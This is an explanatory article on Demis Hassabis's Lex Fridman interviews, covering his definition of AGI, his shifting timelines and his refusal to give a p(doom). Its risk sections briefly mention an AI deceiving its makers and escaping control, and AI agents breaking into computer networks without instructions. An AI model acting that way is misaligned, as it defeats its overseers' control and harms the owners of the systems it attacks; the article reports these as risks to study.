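# Demis Hassabis on the Lex Fridman Podcast: AGI by 2030 and the refusal to give a p(doom)

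## The 2022 interview, in which he gave no date for AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcast host, has interviewed him at length twice, in episode 299 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (1 July 2022) and episode 475 (23 July 2025). In 2025 Hassabis forecast even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. He also declined to state a p(doom), the field's slang for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the 2022 interview he gave no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe. He described what general intelligence would be and what the machines of 2022 lacked, and he warned against releasing language models to the public, a warning his employer set aside within nine months.

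### Hassabis, his post and his terms

Hassabis reached master standard at chess at about twelve, helped write the computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager and later took a doctorate in neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as Barchart notes. He often mentions two of the lab's systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

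Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. In August 2026 he became Chair of the lab and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the move as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions around AGI. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) placed it in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it day to day. Press reports that call him its chief are right in substance, but his title is senior vice president, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that Pichai chose no new CEO for the lab. Hassabis was still the lab's CEO at the time of both Fridman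 interviews.

Hassabis uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that matches all the cognitive functions of the human brain, consistently and without obvious gaps. Others define it differently. Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) defined AGI as systems that can outsmart humans, which is a different thing to forecast. Scaling, another term he uses often, means improving AI by adding computing power and data to methods that already work.

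The 2022 podcast interview is useful as a record mostly because of its length. It runs for more than two hours, which gives Hassabis room for qualifications that a news report would cut. Fridman also raised many of the same subjects with him three years later. However, Fridman openly admires Hassabis and rarely presses him.

### What would count as general intelligence

Fridman began the 2022 interview with the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in written conversation. Hassabis wanted to retire it as a formal test. He argued that Turing had meant it as a thought experiment and had left out details a real test needs, such as how much the judge knows and how long the questioning lasts. He recalled a program that some people had credited with passing because it posed as a child. An expert who knew how the program worked would have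 been a very different judge.

He proposed instead that researchers test a system on "maybe thousands, perhaps even millions of tasks" and see whether it reaches human level or better across the whole range of cognition. His view came partly from a chess match he had followed as a student, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He came away more impressed by Kasparov, who played at roughly the machine's level and could also ride a bike, speak several languages and go into politics. Deep Blue lacked that generality and could not play even tic-tac-toe. It also had not learned its chess knowledge, which programmers had coded by hand.

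Fridman objected that language might substitute for all the other tasks, because a machine that can talk competently about anything has already shown a wide range of ability. Hassabis partly agreed. He saw a hint of this in Gato, a single DeepMind network that handled many unrelated tasks, but he did not accept that language was the only ability that mattered.

As a definition this improves on Turing's, because a machine cannot satisfy it by fooling a naive judge. As a test it is unfinished. Hassabis did not say who would draw up the list of tasks, whether "human level" meant a typical adult or the best specialist in each one, or how many failures a general intelligence could be allowed. Those choices could shift the arrival of AGI by years. (In 2025 he came back with more concrete tests.)

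He was more precise about creativity, which he defined as producing something original that is useful for a purpose. He ranked it in three levels:

- **Interpolation** is averaging. Show a system millions of pictures of cats, ask for a typical cat, and it will produce one.
- **Extrapolation** goes past the examples. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself and arrived at Move 37, an idea in its second game against Lee that no human player had thought of in the long history of Go.
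- **Invention** would be to come up with Go itself, or a game as good.

Hassabis thought the AI of 2022 could interpolate and extrapolate but not invent. As an example, he imagined asking a human designer for a game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, is beautiful, and fits into three or four hours of play. A person can work from that description, but Hassabis said there was no way yet to specify such abstract notions to a machine, because the systems lacked high-level concepts that they "truly understand" and could combine.

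He applied the same ranking to science. He said the credit for AlphaFold belonged to its makers, just as the credit for Galileo's discoveries belongs to Galileo and not to his telescope. A machine would earn its own Nobel Prize by producing something like general relativity unprompted. Fridman countered that the next century's Nobel-winning ideas might already be scattered across the internet, where a system that could consider all of it at once would find them. "They could be," Hassabis replied. He expected many breakthroughs to come from unnoticed links between fields, and he granted that nobody creates in a vacuum. But he still believed in a further kind of idea that could not be reached by averaging what is already known. His concessions make it hard to draw the line between extrapolation and invention in any particular case.

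In under two years, Hassabis considerably revised part of the diagnosis he had given Fridman. In February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *Demis Hassabis* what the believers in scaling had got right. Hassabis answered that large models had "clearly got some form of concepts and abstractions", and that five years earlier he would have expected this to need a new algorithm. He still had a reservation about explicit, neatly separable concepts.

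### Scale, and the leaps still missing

Fridman asked whether ideas or engineering would solve intelligence. Hassabis said it would take both, in proportions that change over time. He said ideas had mattered most in DeepMind's early years, and he counted three or four huge leaps since 2010, including deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He added that "maybe there's a few more still needed." He said engineering and data were becoming more important as AGI came closer, and that results such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had persuaded him that scale was a "necessary, but perhaps not sufficient part" of the solution.

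Hassabis was a little firmer than that "perhaps" when he later told Patel that large models alone were "probably insufficient" and that he wanted to add planning and search of the kind used in AlphaGo. He called it an empirical question whether scaling would hit a wall, and said the lab split its effort about evenly between scaling and invention. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he named the missing advances, which he had left as a "few more" leaps in 2022, as continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency.

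This position makes forecasting awkward. People who think scale is enough can estimate a year from the growth of computing power, but that method doesn't work if AGI also depends on ideas nobody has had yet. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, who by Hassabis's account always thought in terms of compute curves, has given numerical forecasts for decades, while Hassabis has been vaguer.

### The dates he gave elsewhere

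Hassabis came closest to a forecast in the 2022 interview when he said he hoped for a virtual cell, a simulation good enough for scientists to experiment on, "maybe in the next 10 years". When Fridman asked whether an AI might earn a Nobel Prize this century, he said it would depend on what kind of AI people built.

Fridman did not press Hassabis for a year, so the lack of one is not much evidence of reticence. Less than four months before the Fridman episode appeared, the mathematician Hannah Fry had asked Hassabis outright for a date on DeepMind's own podcast, in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), dated 15 March 2022. *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts William Kiely transcribed for the forum LessWrong, quotes his answer that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see AGI "in the next decade or two", which means between 2032 and 2042.

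In May 2023, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that Fortune (2023) covered, Hassabis said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". He told Patel in February 2024 that he had no "specific numbers" but would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". In under two years, then, the far end of his range moved from about 2042 to about 2034.

Hassabis may have changed his mind less than the arithmetic suggests. "I wouldn't be surprised" commits the speaker to very little and is not a median estimate. He also told Patel that the founders had thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project and that it was on track, which points to 2030. Legg had told the company's podcast in February 2022 that he had long put the chance of AGI by "2030-ish" at about 50-50. If Hassabis privately shared that estimate all along, "a decade or two" was a cautious public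 version of it. But the success of chatbots may also have changed his view, and the steady twenty-year plan may be partly hindsight. His public remarks from those years are consistent with either explanation.

### The warning about deployment, and what followed

Late in the 2022 interview, Fridman brought up a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Hassabis did not see "one iota" of sentience in any existing system and thought the engineer was projecting. Fridman then asked what would happen when millions of people believed the same thing, and why AI should always remain a tool rather than become a friend.

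Hassabis replied that large language models were not ready to deploy at scale because "we don't understand them well enough yet". Researchers first needed tools to analyse what the models were doing and guard rails to limit what they could do. He also wanted some ethical questions settled first, such as whether an AI must always say that it is an AI ("Probably yes"). He called for controlled experiments, "not live A B testing out in the world". An A/B test gives different versions of a product to real users and compares the results, which is harmless for a game app. With something as powerful as AI, he argued, a fault might do a great deal of harm before anyone could fix it. He was concerned about people misusing the technology and, eventually, about systems with agency of their own, but he did not estimate the probability of either.

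For the same reason, he preferred to build AI as a tool first, and without consciousness if there was a choice. He did not say it should stay a tool forever, only that this first stage was for learning what the systems could do. AlphaFold gave him an example of careful release, since DeepMind had consulted about thirty bioethicists and other experts before publishing it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the interview. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, initially running on a version of LaMDA, the model Fridman had asked about. Hassabis cannot fairly be held responsible for that launch, because other Google teams built Bard, but he can be for Gemini. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put him in charge. The combined lab released Gemini that December, and by August 2026 the Gemini app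 had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis.

His conditions had been partly met by then. Training on human ratings had become a standard guard rail, and Hassabis told Patel that his lab had helped pioneer it. But the models were still not well understood. In the same conversation, two months after Gemini's release, he said that analysis techniques were not yet sophisticated enough to locate where in a network a given improvement happens, and that there were no good tests for whether a system can deceive its users. He also judged the systems of the day "not dangerous", though they might become so within a few years. That could justify releasing them, but it is a different standard from the one he set in 2022, when he considered ignorance of how the models worked reason enough to wait.

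Hassabis himself attributes Google's turn to competition. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February, adding that it was better to do it on one's own terms. But he was talking about the threat to Google's search business, and the remark does not address the safety condition. He had given Patel a benefit rather than a reason, saying that chatbots had alerted governments and the wider public to what was coming. He has a point, since a laboratory experiment, however careful, would not have had that effect.

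Hassabis told Fridman in 2022 that as wide a group as possible, well beyond the technologists, should have a say in deployment. In the event, the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT prompted Google's reorganisation, as Fortune reported. One forum commenter had expected commercial pressure to prevail. Responding to Kiely's excerpts in *DeepMind*, where Hassabis also floats a possible pause in development as AGI approaches, the commenter predicted that such restraint would not last once serious money was involved, and that Google would "simply ignore" the committee that was supposed to oversee DeepMind's most powerful systems. After the 2023 merger, the same commenter argued that the lab had come under pressure to become "a more product-focused division". The commenter admitted to "speculating wildly" about the merger, but was right about the direction of the pressure.

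Hassabis has since come close to the commenter's view of the forces involved. In June 2026, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported his worry about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, in what he called "the most ferocious competitive environment". Whether he could have resisted those forces is still disputed. If DeepMind had kept its models in the laboratory, it would not have stopped OpenAI, and it might have lost the computing power and influence that Hassabis says he wants to use for safety. The commenter doubted that he ever had a choice.

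## The 2025 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030

Hassabis gave a probability for AGI by 2030 in his second interview with Fridman, in July 2025. "You've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030," Fridman said. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis replied that his estimate was "sort of 50% chance" in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". People often shorten this to "AGI by 2030", which omits that he thought it just as likely that AGI would not arrive by then.

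He had used the figure before. In a January 2026 conversation at Davos, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

The forecast has to be read with his definition of AGI, which he called "quite a high bar". He regards the brain as roughly a general Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and he takes modern civilisation as evidence of how general it is. AGI would have to match that generality. He said the systems of 2025 had jagged intelligence, meaning they were very good at some things and badly flawed at others, and that they lacked true invention. Someone with a lower bar could agree with him about where the technology is going and still give an earlier date.

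### How he would recognise AGI

Hassabis would check for gaps by first running a system through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. He would then give it to a few hundred of the world's best experts, "the Terence Taos of each subject area" (Tao is a leading mathematician), for a month or two. If none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident. This answers some questions he left open in 2022, such as who would judge the system and for how long, but the result would still depend heavily on what counts as an obvious flaw.

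Fridman thought that within weeks the experts would take the system's astonishing abilities for granted and focus on the one thing it did badly, even though people have clear limits too. He suspected that a single startling achievement would persuade them more than performance on 10,000 tasks. Hassabis wanted both kinds of evidence and called such achievements "lighthouse moments." Besides a new hypothesis about physics, his examples were coming up with special and general relativity when given everything written up to 1900, and inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would look for several of these, in more than one field.

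Hassabis thought the best scientists would understand the result. He said Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen could play a chess move he would never have found, and then explain to him why it worked. He considered the ability to explain things simply part of intelligence.

The relativity test is attractive because the answer is known, but its difficulty depends heavily on the cut-off year, which has changed. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a version that stops at 1911 and asks only for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. That version is much easier than one with a 1900 cut-off. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and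 the equivalence principle, the idea that a freely falling observer feels no gravity. By 1911 Einstein had published both the equivalence principle and special relativity, so a system could read about them, whereas with a 1900 cut-off it would have to discover them.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the 1900 version. He trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on roughly 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text from before 1900. He filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics, then gave the model the experimental results that had led physicists to those theories. At one point its output stated that light must come in separate pieces, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. Elsewhere its output described particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. *Can AI Follow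 In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites the project, *Machina Mirabilis*, as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test.

The failure shows little. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a study of models trained on historical text, reports that the base version of GPT-1900, a model of the same size and cut-off, scored 23.9% on the harder half of a standard set of school science questions. Most of the questions have four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Some assume later science, which is unfair to a model trained on Victorian text, but a model scoring near chance was never going to discover relativity. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, which is more text than survives from the nineteenth century.

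Adding more text increases the risk that a modern account of an old event can slip into the training data, and even one such textbook would ruin the result of this test. *A Language Model from 1913* checked several historical models against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their knowledge generally stayed within their cut-offs, but the paper warns that this does not rule out a leak.

Invented worlds avoid the problem because nobody has written textbooks about them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* uses them to test four steps of a physicist's work separately: inferring a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, predicting from it and reviewing the result. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also recommends artificial worlds, alongside historical tests like Hassabis's, and gives a further reason for both. AI systems might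 rediscover relativity and work out the laws of made-up worlds yet produce nothing comparable in real physics, because the theories still to be found could be too complicated or impossible to test. AGI could therefore exist without producing a new Einstein, so a historical test is fairer than waiting for one.

### Solving problems and posing them

Hassabis told Fridman that choosing the right question is the hardest part of science, and that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than settling one. A good conjecture splits the possibilities roughly in two, so scientists learn something whether it is true or false, and they can test it with the tools they have. He called the ability to come up with such conjectures taste or judgment, and said today's systems definitely did not have it.

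He was more hopeful about AI solving conjectures. DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and he thought AI systems might soon solve "pretty hard conjectures" and "maybe eventually" a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. His caution was soon outdated, as AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026.

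That does not meet Hassabis's demand for a new conjecture, because people had posed the problems and already decided that they mattered. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, though, because a long proof usually needs intermediate claims that nobody has stated before. Whoever finds the proof has to guess which of them are worth proving, which is a kind of conjecture. But an intermediate claim can be judged by whether it helps to reach the fixed goal. A free-standing conjecture has no such built-in test, and Hassabis's criterion was that someone like Tao should find it deep. A better sign would be a question that an AI system raised first and that mathematicians then chose to work on for its own sake.

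At Davos he said mathematics and coding would advance first because a machine can check the output. Checking a prediction about a chemical compound may need an experiment, which takes time however accurate the prediction is. But he listed "coming up with the question in the first place" among the missing capabilities.

### The second 50/50

About twelve minutes after the forecast, Hassabis said it was "kind of 50/50" whether scaling the existing methods would be enough for AGI or new ideas would be needed. People easily confuse this estimate with the forecast. Fridman had asked whether progress would hit a wall. Hassabis saw plenty of room in three kinds of scaling at once: pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data; post-training, in which developers refine it; and inference, in which it gets more computing time to work on an answer. He was not very worried about running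 out of human data, since good simulations could generate more.

This second figure has no date attached, but it limits what the first can mean. If scaling has a 50% chance of being enough, and the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is also 50%, then the chances of AGI by 2030 in the two cases must add up to 100%. Say the chance is 80% if scaling suffices. It must then be 20% if AGI needs new ideas:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

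A split of 60% and 40% would fit the 50% forecast equally well. Hassabis gave neither number, so nobody can tell how much his forecast depends on scaling. A reader who is sure that scaling will fall short should probably lower his 50% figure, unless Hassabis expects new ideas to arrive about as fast as new data centres.

Hassabis estimated that Google's AI groups and DeepMind had produced 80–90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and said he would back his lab to make the next one. He liked it "when the terrain gets harder", because inventing is harder than copying. The head of a lab competing for talent would be expected to say this, and a good record of past discoveries does not show when the next will come. At Davos he thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients". One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He told Kantrowitz (2026)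 that month, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that it "has not been cracked yet".

### AlphaEvolve and the program that improves itself

AI might also find the missing ideas itself. Fridman brought up AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write better programs. It had already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Could AGI turn out to be a simple program that keeps improving itself?

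Hassabis saw no reason in principle why a later AI system could not improve itself without human help, but said "I'm not sure it's even desirable", because it would be a hard takeoff scenario, a very fast rise in ability driven by AI improving AI. In AlphaEvolve, people still made various decisions. The systems of 2025 were not good enough to run the whole loop alone, and he traced this to the same weakness that kept them from inventing Go. They did well with a narrow target such as faster matrix multiplication, but the instruction "Make a better version of yourself" was too vague for them.

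Fridman suggested that small improvements, accumulating and gradually slowing down, might be enough. Hassabis agreed that incremental progress would look like this, but he doubted whether AI systems could make big leaps. He thought it unclear whether something like AlphaEvolve could have come up with the transformer in 2017. Many systems could improve incrementally on an existing approach, he said, but none had unequivocally shown a big leap. The evolutionary programs of the 1990s never evolved properties that their makers had not put in, whereas natural evolution got from bacteria to people. Hassabis thought modern language models might help close that gap, which he saw as one route to such leaps.

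By May 2026, Hassabis saw a partial version of the self-improvement loop. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive. He added that all the leading labs were working on the stronger kind, which offered gains in speed but also carried risks.

### What waiting does to the forecast

If AGI has not arrived, a forecast of a 50% chance by a fixed date should fall as the date approaches, unless the forecaster has become more confident that AGI will arrive soon. This can be illustrated with a simple model (not Hassabis's) in which the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. A 50% chance over the five years to mid-2030 then requires a yearly chance *h* of about 13%, from (1 − *h*)⁵ = 0.5. If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, about 3.6 years remain, and the chance of AGI by mid-2030 has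 fallen to about 40%. To keep the forecast at 50%, the forecaster has to raise the yearly chance to about 17.5%.

The assumption of a constant chance is crude. If Hassabis never expected AGI before 2028, the probability would drop much less after a 2026 without AGI. The calculation still helps in interpreting what he said next, because his forecast changed.

At Davos in January, Hassabis said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. That month, in the same week as Google's developer conference, he told an audience at Stanford that it was only a few years away, in 2030 "plus or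 minus a year". McDowell (2026) published that conversation in June. 澎湃新闻 renders this forecast as three to five years with an error of at most a year, which counts the margin twice, because 2029 to 2031 is already three to five years from 2026.

The clearest change came in October, when Ben Cohen interviewed Hassabis for *The Wall Street Journal*. "It's soon," Hassabis said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala reports that Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. He gave no probability. If he meant a 50% chance by then, the yearly chance in the same illustration is between 21% and 29%, roughly double the starting figure.

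How much Hassabis has changed his forecast depends on which earlier statement is used for comparison. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that he long insisted AGI was at least five to ten years away. Kanchwala calls the exact trajectory disputed because other outlets quote longer timelines from early 2026. Some of the confusion comes from comparing a range with a 50% estimate. A range of five to ten years from 2025 starts in 2030, the year by which he gave Fridman a 50% chance of AGI.

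His reasons can be guessed at, but they are not well documented. Axios attributed his view to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to AI agents, which were visibly starting to work. If that moved his odds on scaling from 50% to 70%, the 80/20 split above would give 62% by 2030. 澎湃新闻 cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs as one basis for the new date, but this is less convincing. Isomorphic has raised $2.1 billion and reported large gains in predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins, but its tools are specialised, and their success is weak evidence of progress towards a system that must have no gaps. Hassabis also told Axios that some of his language that month was deliberately "a little bit provocative", to make governments and economists prepare.

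### Too late, too early or too strict

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks Hassabis's date is too late. In Paris in early 2025, he predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. At Davos, sitting beside Hassabis, he said this prediction would not prove far off and that it was very hard to see it taking longer than a few years. He argues that models that are good at coding and AI research help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Hassabis treats this loop as an open question. Amodei granted that AI cannot speed up every part of it, such as making chips or training models. They differ mainly over how much of intelligence the loop can reach. Amodei starts from code, where AI already does much of the work, while Hassabis starts from the natural sciences, where someone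 has to run the experiment.

Their stated dates have since moved closer together, but their definitions have not. A machine could do nearly every existing job at an expert's level and still fail to invent Go. Benjamin Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, sets an even lower bar. The forum's council on AGI requires human-like performance across a range of digital settings. Larsen is willing to describe AGI itself as jagged, whereas for Hassabis jaggedness shows that a system is not AGI.

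Hassabis's bar for AGI may be too high. 程 joked that a rival's AGI had arrived the month before and that Hassabis's must be on another timeline, and the complaint behind the joke is fair. Almost no human could pass the lighthouse tests, so a system might match any ordinary person at everything and still not qualify. Hassabis would presumably answer that his standard is the human brain, and that a human brain did produce relativity. That is consistent, but it requires one machine to have the combined range of the most gifted people who ever lived. It also makes his date hard to compare with forecasts about work and the economy, which a system could change greatly without ever posing a deep question.

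Economists are the sceptics Hassabis mentions most. At Stanford he said they ask where AI is in the GDP figures, which challenges his claims about AI's impact more than his date. A better case for a later date comes from his own remarks. He told Fridman that nobody was sure what mechanism would produce a leap like Einstein's, and he requires that kind of leap for AGI. His 50% forecast therefore depended on scaling alone producing that ability, or on someone discovering the mechanism by 2030. The two-to-three-year window depends on the same thing and allows less time.

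## Why he would not put a number on the risk of catastrophe

Hassabis gave odds on when AGI would arrive, but not on whether AI would end in disaster. About two hours into the 2025 interview, Fridman asked for his p(doom), calling it a ridiculous question. Hassabis said he had no number, because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he did not know how other people got theirs. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

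Fridman had asked how likely human civilisation is to destroy itself, which could happen through a nuclear war in which AI played no part. Hassabis answered only about AI, and the two probabilities can be quite different. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the predictions. The forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 is less than 5%, compared with 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause.

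### How the argument runs

Hassabis said nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off or how controllable they will be. Some of the problems may turn out easier than people expect, and others harder.

A p(doom) has to combine all these unknowns, and a made-up example shows how badly that can go. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to become powerful enough, to improve too fast for people to adapt, and to escape their control. If the most anyone can say is that each step has between a 20% and an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is somewhere between 0.8% and 51%:

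0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Someone who expects disaster would reverse the calculation and list three things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Giving each the same 20% to 80% chance puts the risk of catastrophe between 49% and 99%. So the answer depends heavily on how the forecaster frames the question, before any evidence comes in.

Hassabis's list of unknowns counts against putting the risk at either 99.99% or nearly zero. A forecaster would have to be almost sure that control of AI will fail to give the first number, and almost sure that it will hold, or that AI will never be powerful enough for it to matter, to give the second.

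Hassabis said researchers should use the scientific method to define the risks more precisely and to address them. He did not conclude that the risk is unknowable, so his refusal to give a number sounds provisional, although he also called the whole notion of a p(doom) "a little bit" ridiculous.

Hassabis had also refused in early 2024, with a weaker argument, on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, disagreed about it. But experts also disagree about the date of AGI, and he forecasts that. He refused again in a December 2025 conversation with Mike Allen of Axios. According to a summary, he dismissed precise percentages because "no one knows", and added that any non-zero risk deserves significant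 resources.

### Misuse and loss of control

Fridman then asked which worried Hassabis more, people abusing AI or an AI system that learned to deceive its makers and escaped. Hassabis would not rank the two risks. He said they "operate over different timescales" and were equally important to address.

Misuse is the nearer danger, since it takes only a capable tool and an individual or rogue state with bad intentions. Hassabis strongly favours open science, and DeepMind shared AlphaFold with other scientists, but he had not heard a clear solution for keeping powerful systems from bad actors while letting good ones build on them. Loss of control becomes a danger later, as systems grow more autonomous and closer to AGI and their makers have to ensure that the guardrails hold. The two problems are connected. AI might give early warning of a biological or nuclear attack, he said, but only if that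 AI is itself reliable.

The two timescales have since moved closer together. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports Hassabis saying in December 2025 that one form of misuse, cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure, was "probably almost already happening", though perhaps not with very sophisticated AI. In October 2026 he was talking about AI agents that had themselves broken into computer networks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quotes him calling these incidents "early warning shots". He thought they had not been major because the systems were not yet that powerful, and that they could become major within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. An agent hacking a network without instructions is a small example of lost control, and it happened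 well before anything Hassabis would call AGI.

### The great filter

Hassabis sounded more confident about humanity's prospects when discussing aliens in his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said humans are most likely alone. He argued that a slightly different history could have put another civilisation a million years ahead of ours, long enough for self-copying probes to reach every solar system in the galaxy. Radio telescopes should have picked up a "cacophony of voices", but they have picked up nothing.

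The great filter is whatever step stops most life from reaching the stars. If it lies ahead of us, the absence of any sign of aliens suggests that civilisations like ours usually perish. Hassabis found it "somewhat comforting" to be alone, since this probably meant that the filter was behind us, and he was "pretty sure" that it was. His main candidate was the jump to multicellular life. He also suggested human-like intelligence, which has evolved only once on Earth.

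This has very little bearing on AI risk, and Hassabis did not connect the two. If he is right, the absence of any sign of aliens is no longer a reason to think that technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves. But their absence is not reassuring either, because if no other civilisation got this far, there is no record of how one fared with AI. AI would also be a strange explanation for why we see no aliens, because a machine that wiped out its makers could still send out the probes.

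### What other people's numbers measure

People who give a number are often estimating different things. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* spread the remark far beyond the industry. The following month Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure about three times as high, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Amodei gave his in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), after saying he hated the term "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) collected other estimates.

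| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe from AI, no date | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% | Human extinction from AI, no date | Shendruk |
| Alex Turner | One in three | AI killing humanity within ten years | EconoTimes |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | AI going "really, really badly", no date | Axios |
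| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe from AI, no date | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years | CBS News |
| Yann LeCun | No figure | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Scribner |

Few people at the low end give a number. LeCun says any estimate would be a wild guess and offers only a comparison. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, only as above zero. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) reports that Hassabis's colleague Lila Ibrahim also says only that the risk is "not zero". If people who worry less are also less inclined to name a figure, published lists of p(doom)s will skew high. The lowest firm estimate comes from the AI forecasters in Harford's article, who put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at under 0.5%.

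Hinton accepts Hassabis's premise but gives a number anyway. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Surveys have the same problem of definition. In a recent one, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely various kinds of catastrophic harm from AI were between 2025 and 2030 if development continued on its current path. In Scribner's chart of the results, the experts gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to harm from dangerous AI capabilities. They gave 21% to cyberattacks and weapons, and only 12.8% to false information, which came last. These estimates differ from p(doom) in the usual sense, since hardly anyone expects false information to end humanity by 2030.

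For the risk of extinction, Shendruk cites a forecasting exercise from late 2022 that she considers the largest of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and experienced forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Within most groups, the answers ranged from zero to about 75%. The highest group median was 4.75%, among people who study existential risks in general. AI has changed a great deal in the four years since.

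### Even odds for AGI, none for catastrophe

The precision argument does not explain why Hassabis gives a number for AGI but not for catastrophe. He told Fridman "sort of 50%", which listeners would understand as a rough estimate. In *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, he said he had "a probability distribution around the timings", which is how forecasters express uncertainty. He could also give a wide range for the risk of catastrophe, which would avoid the objection about precision.

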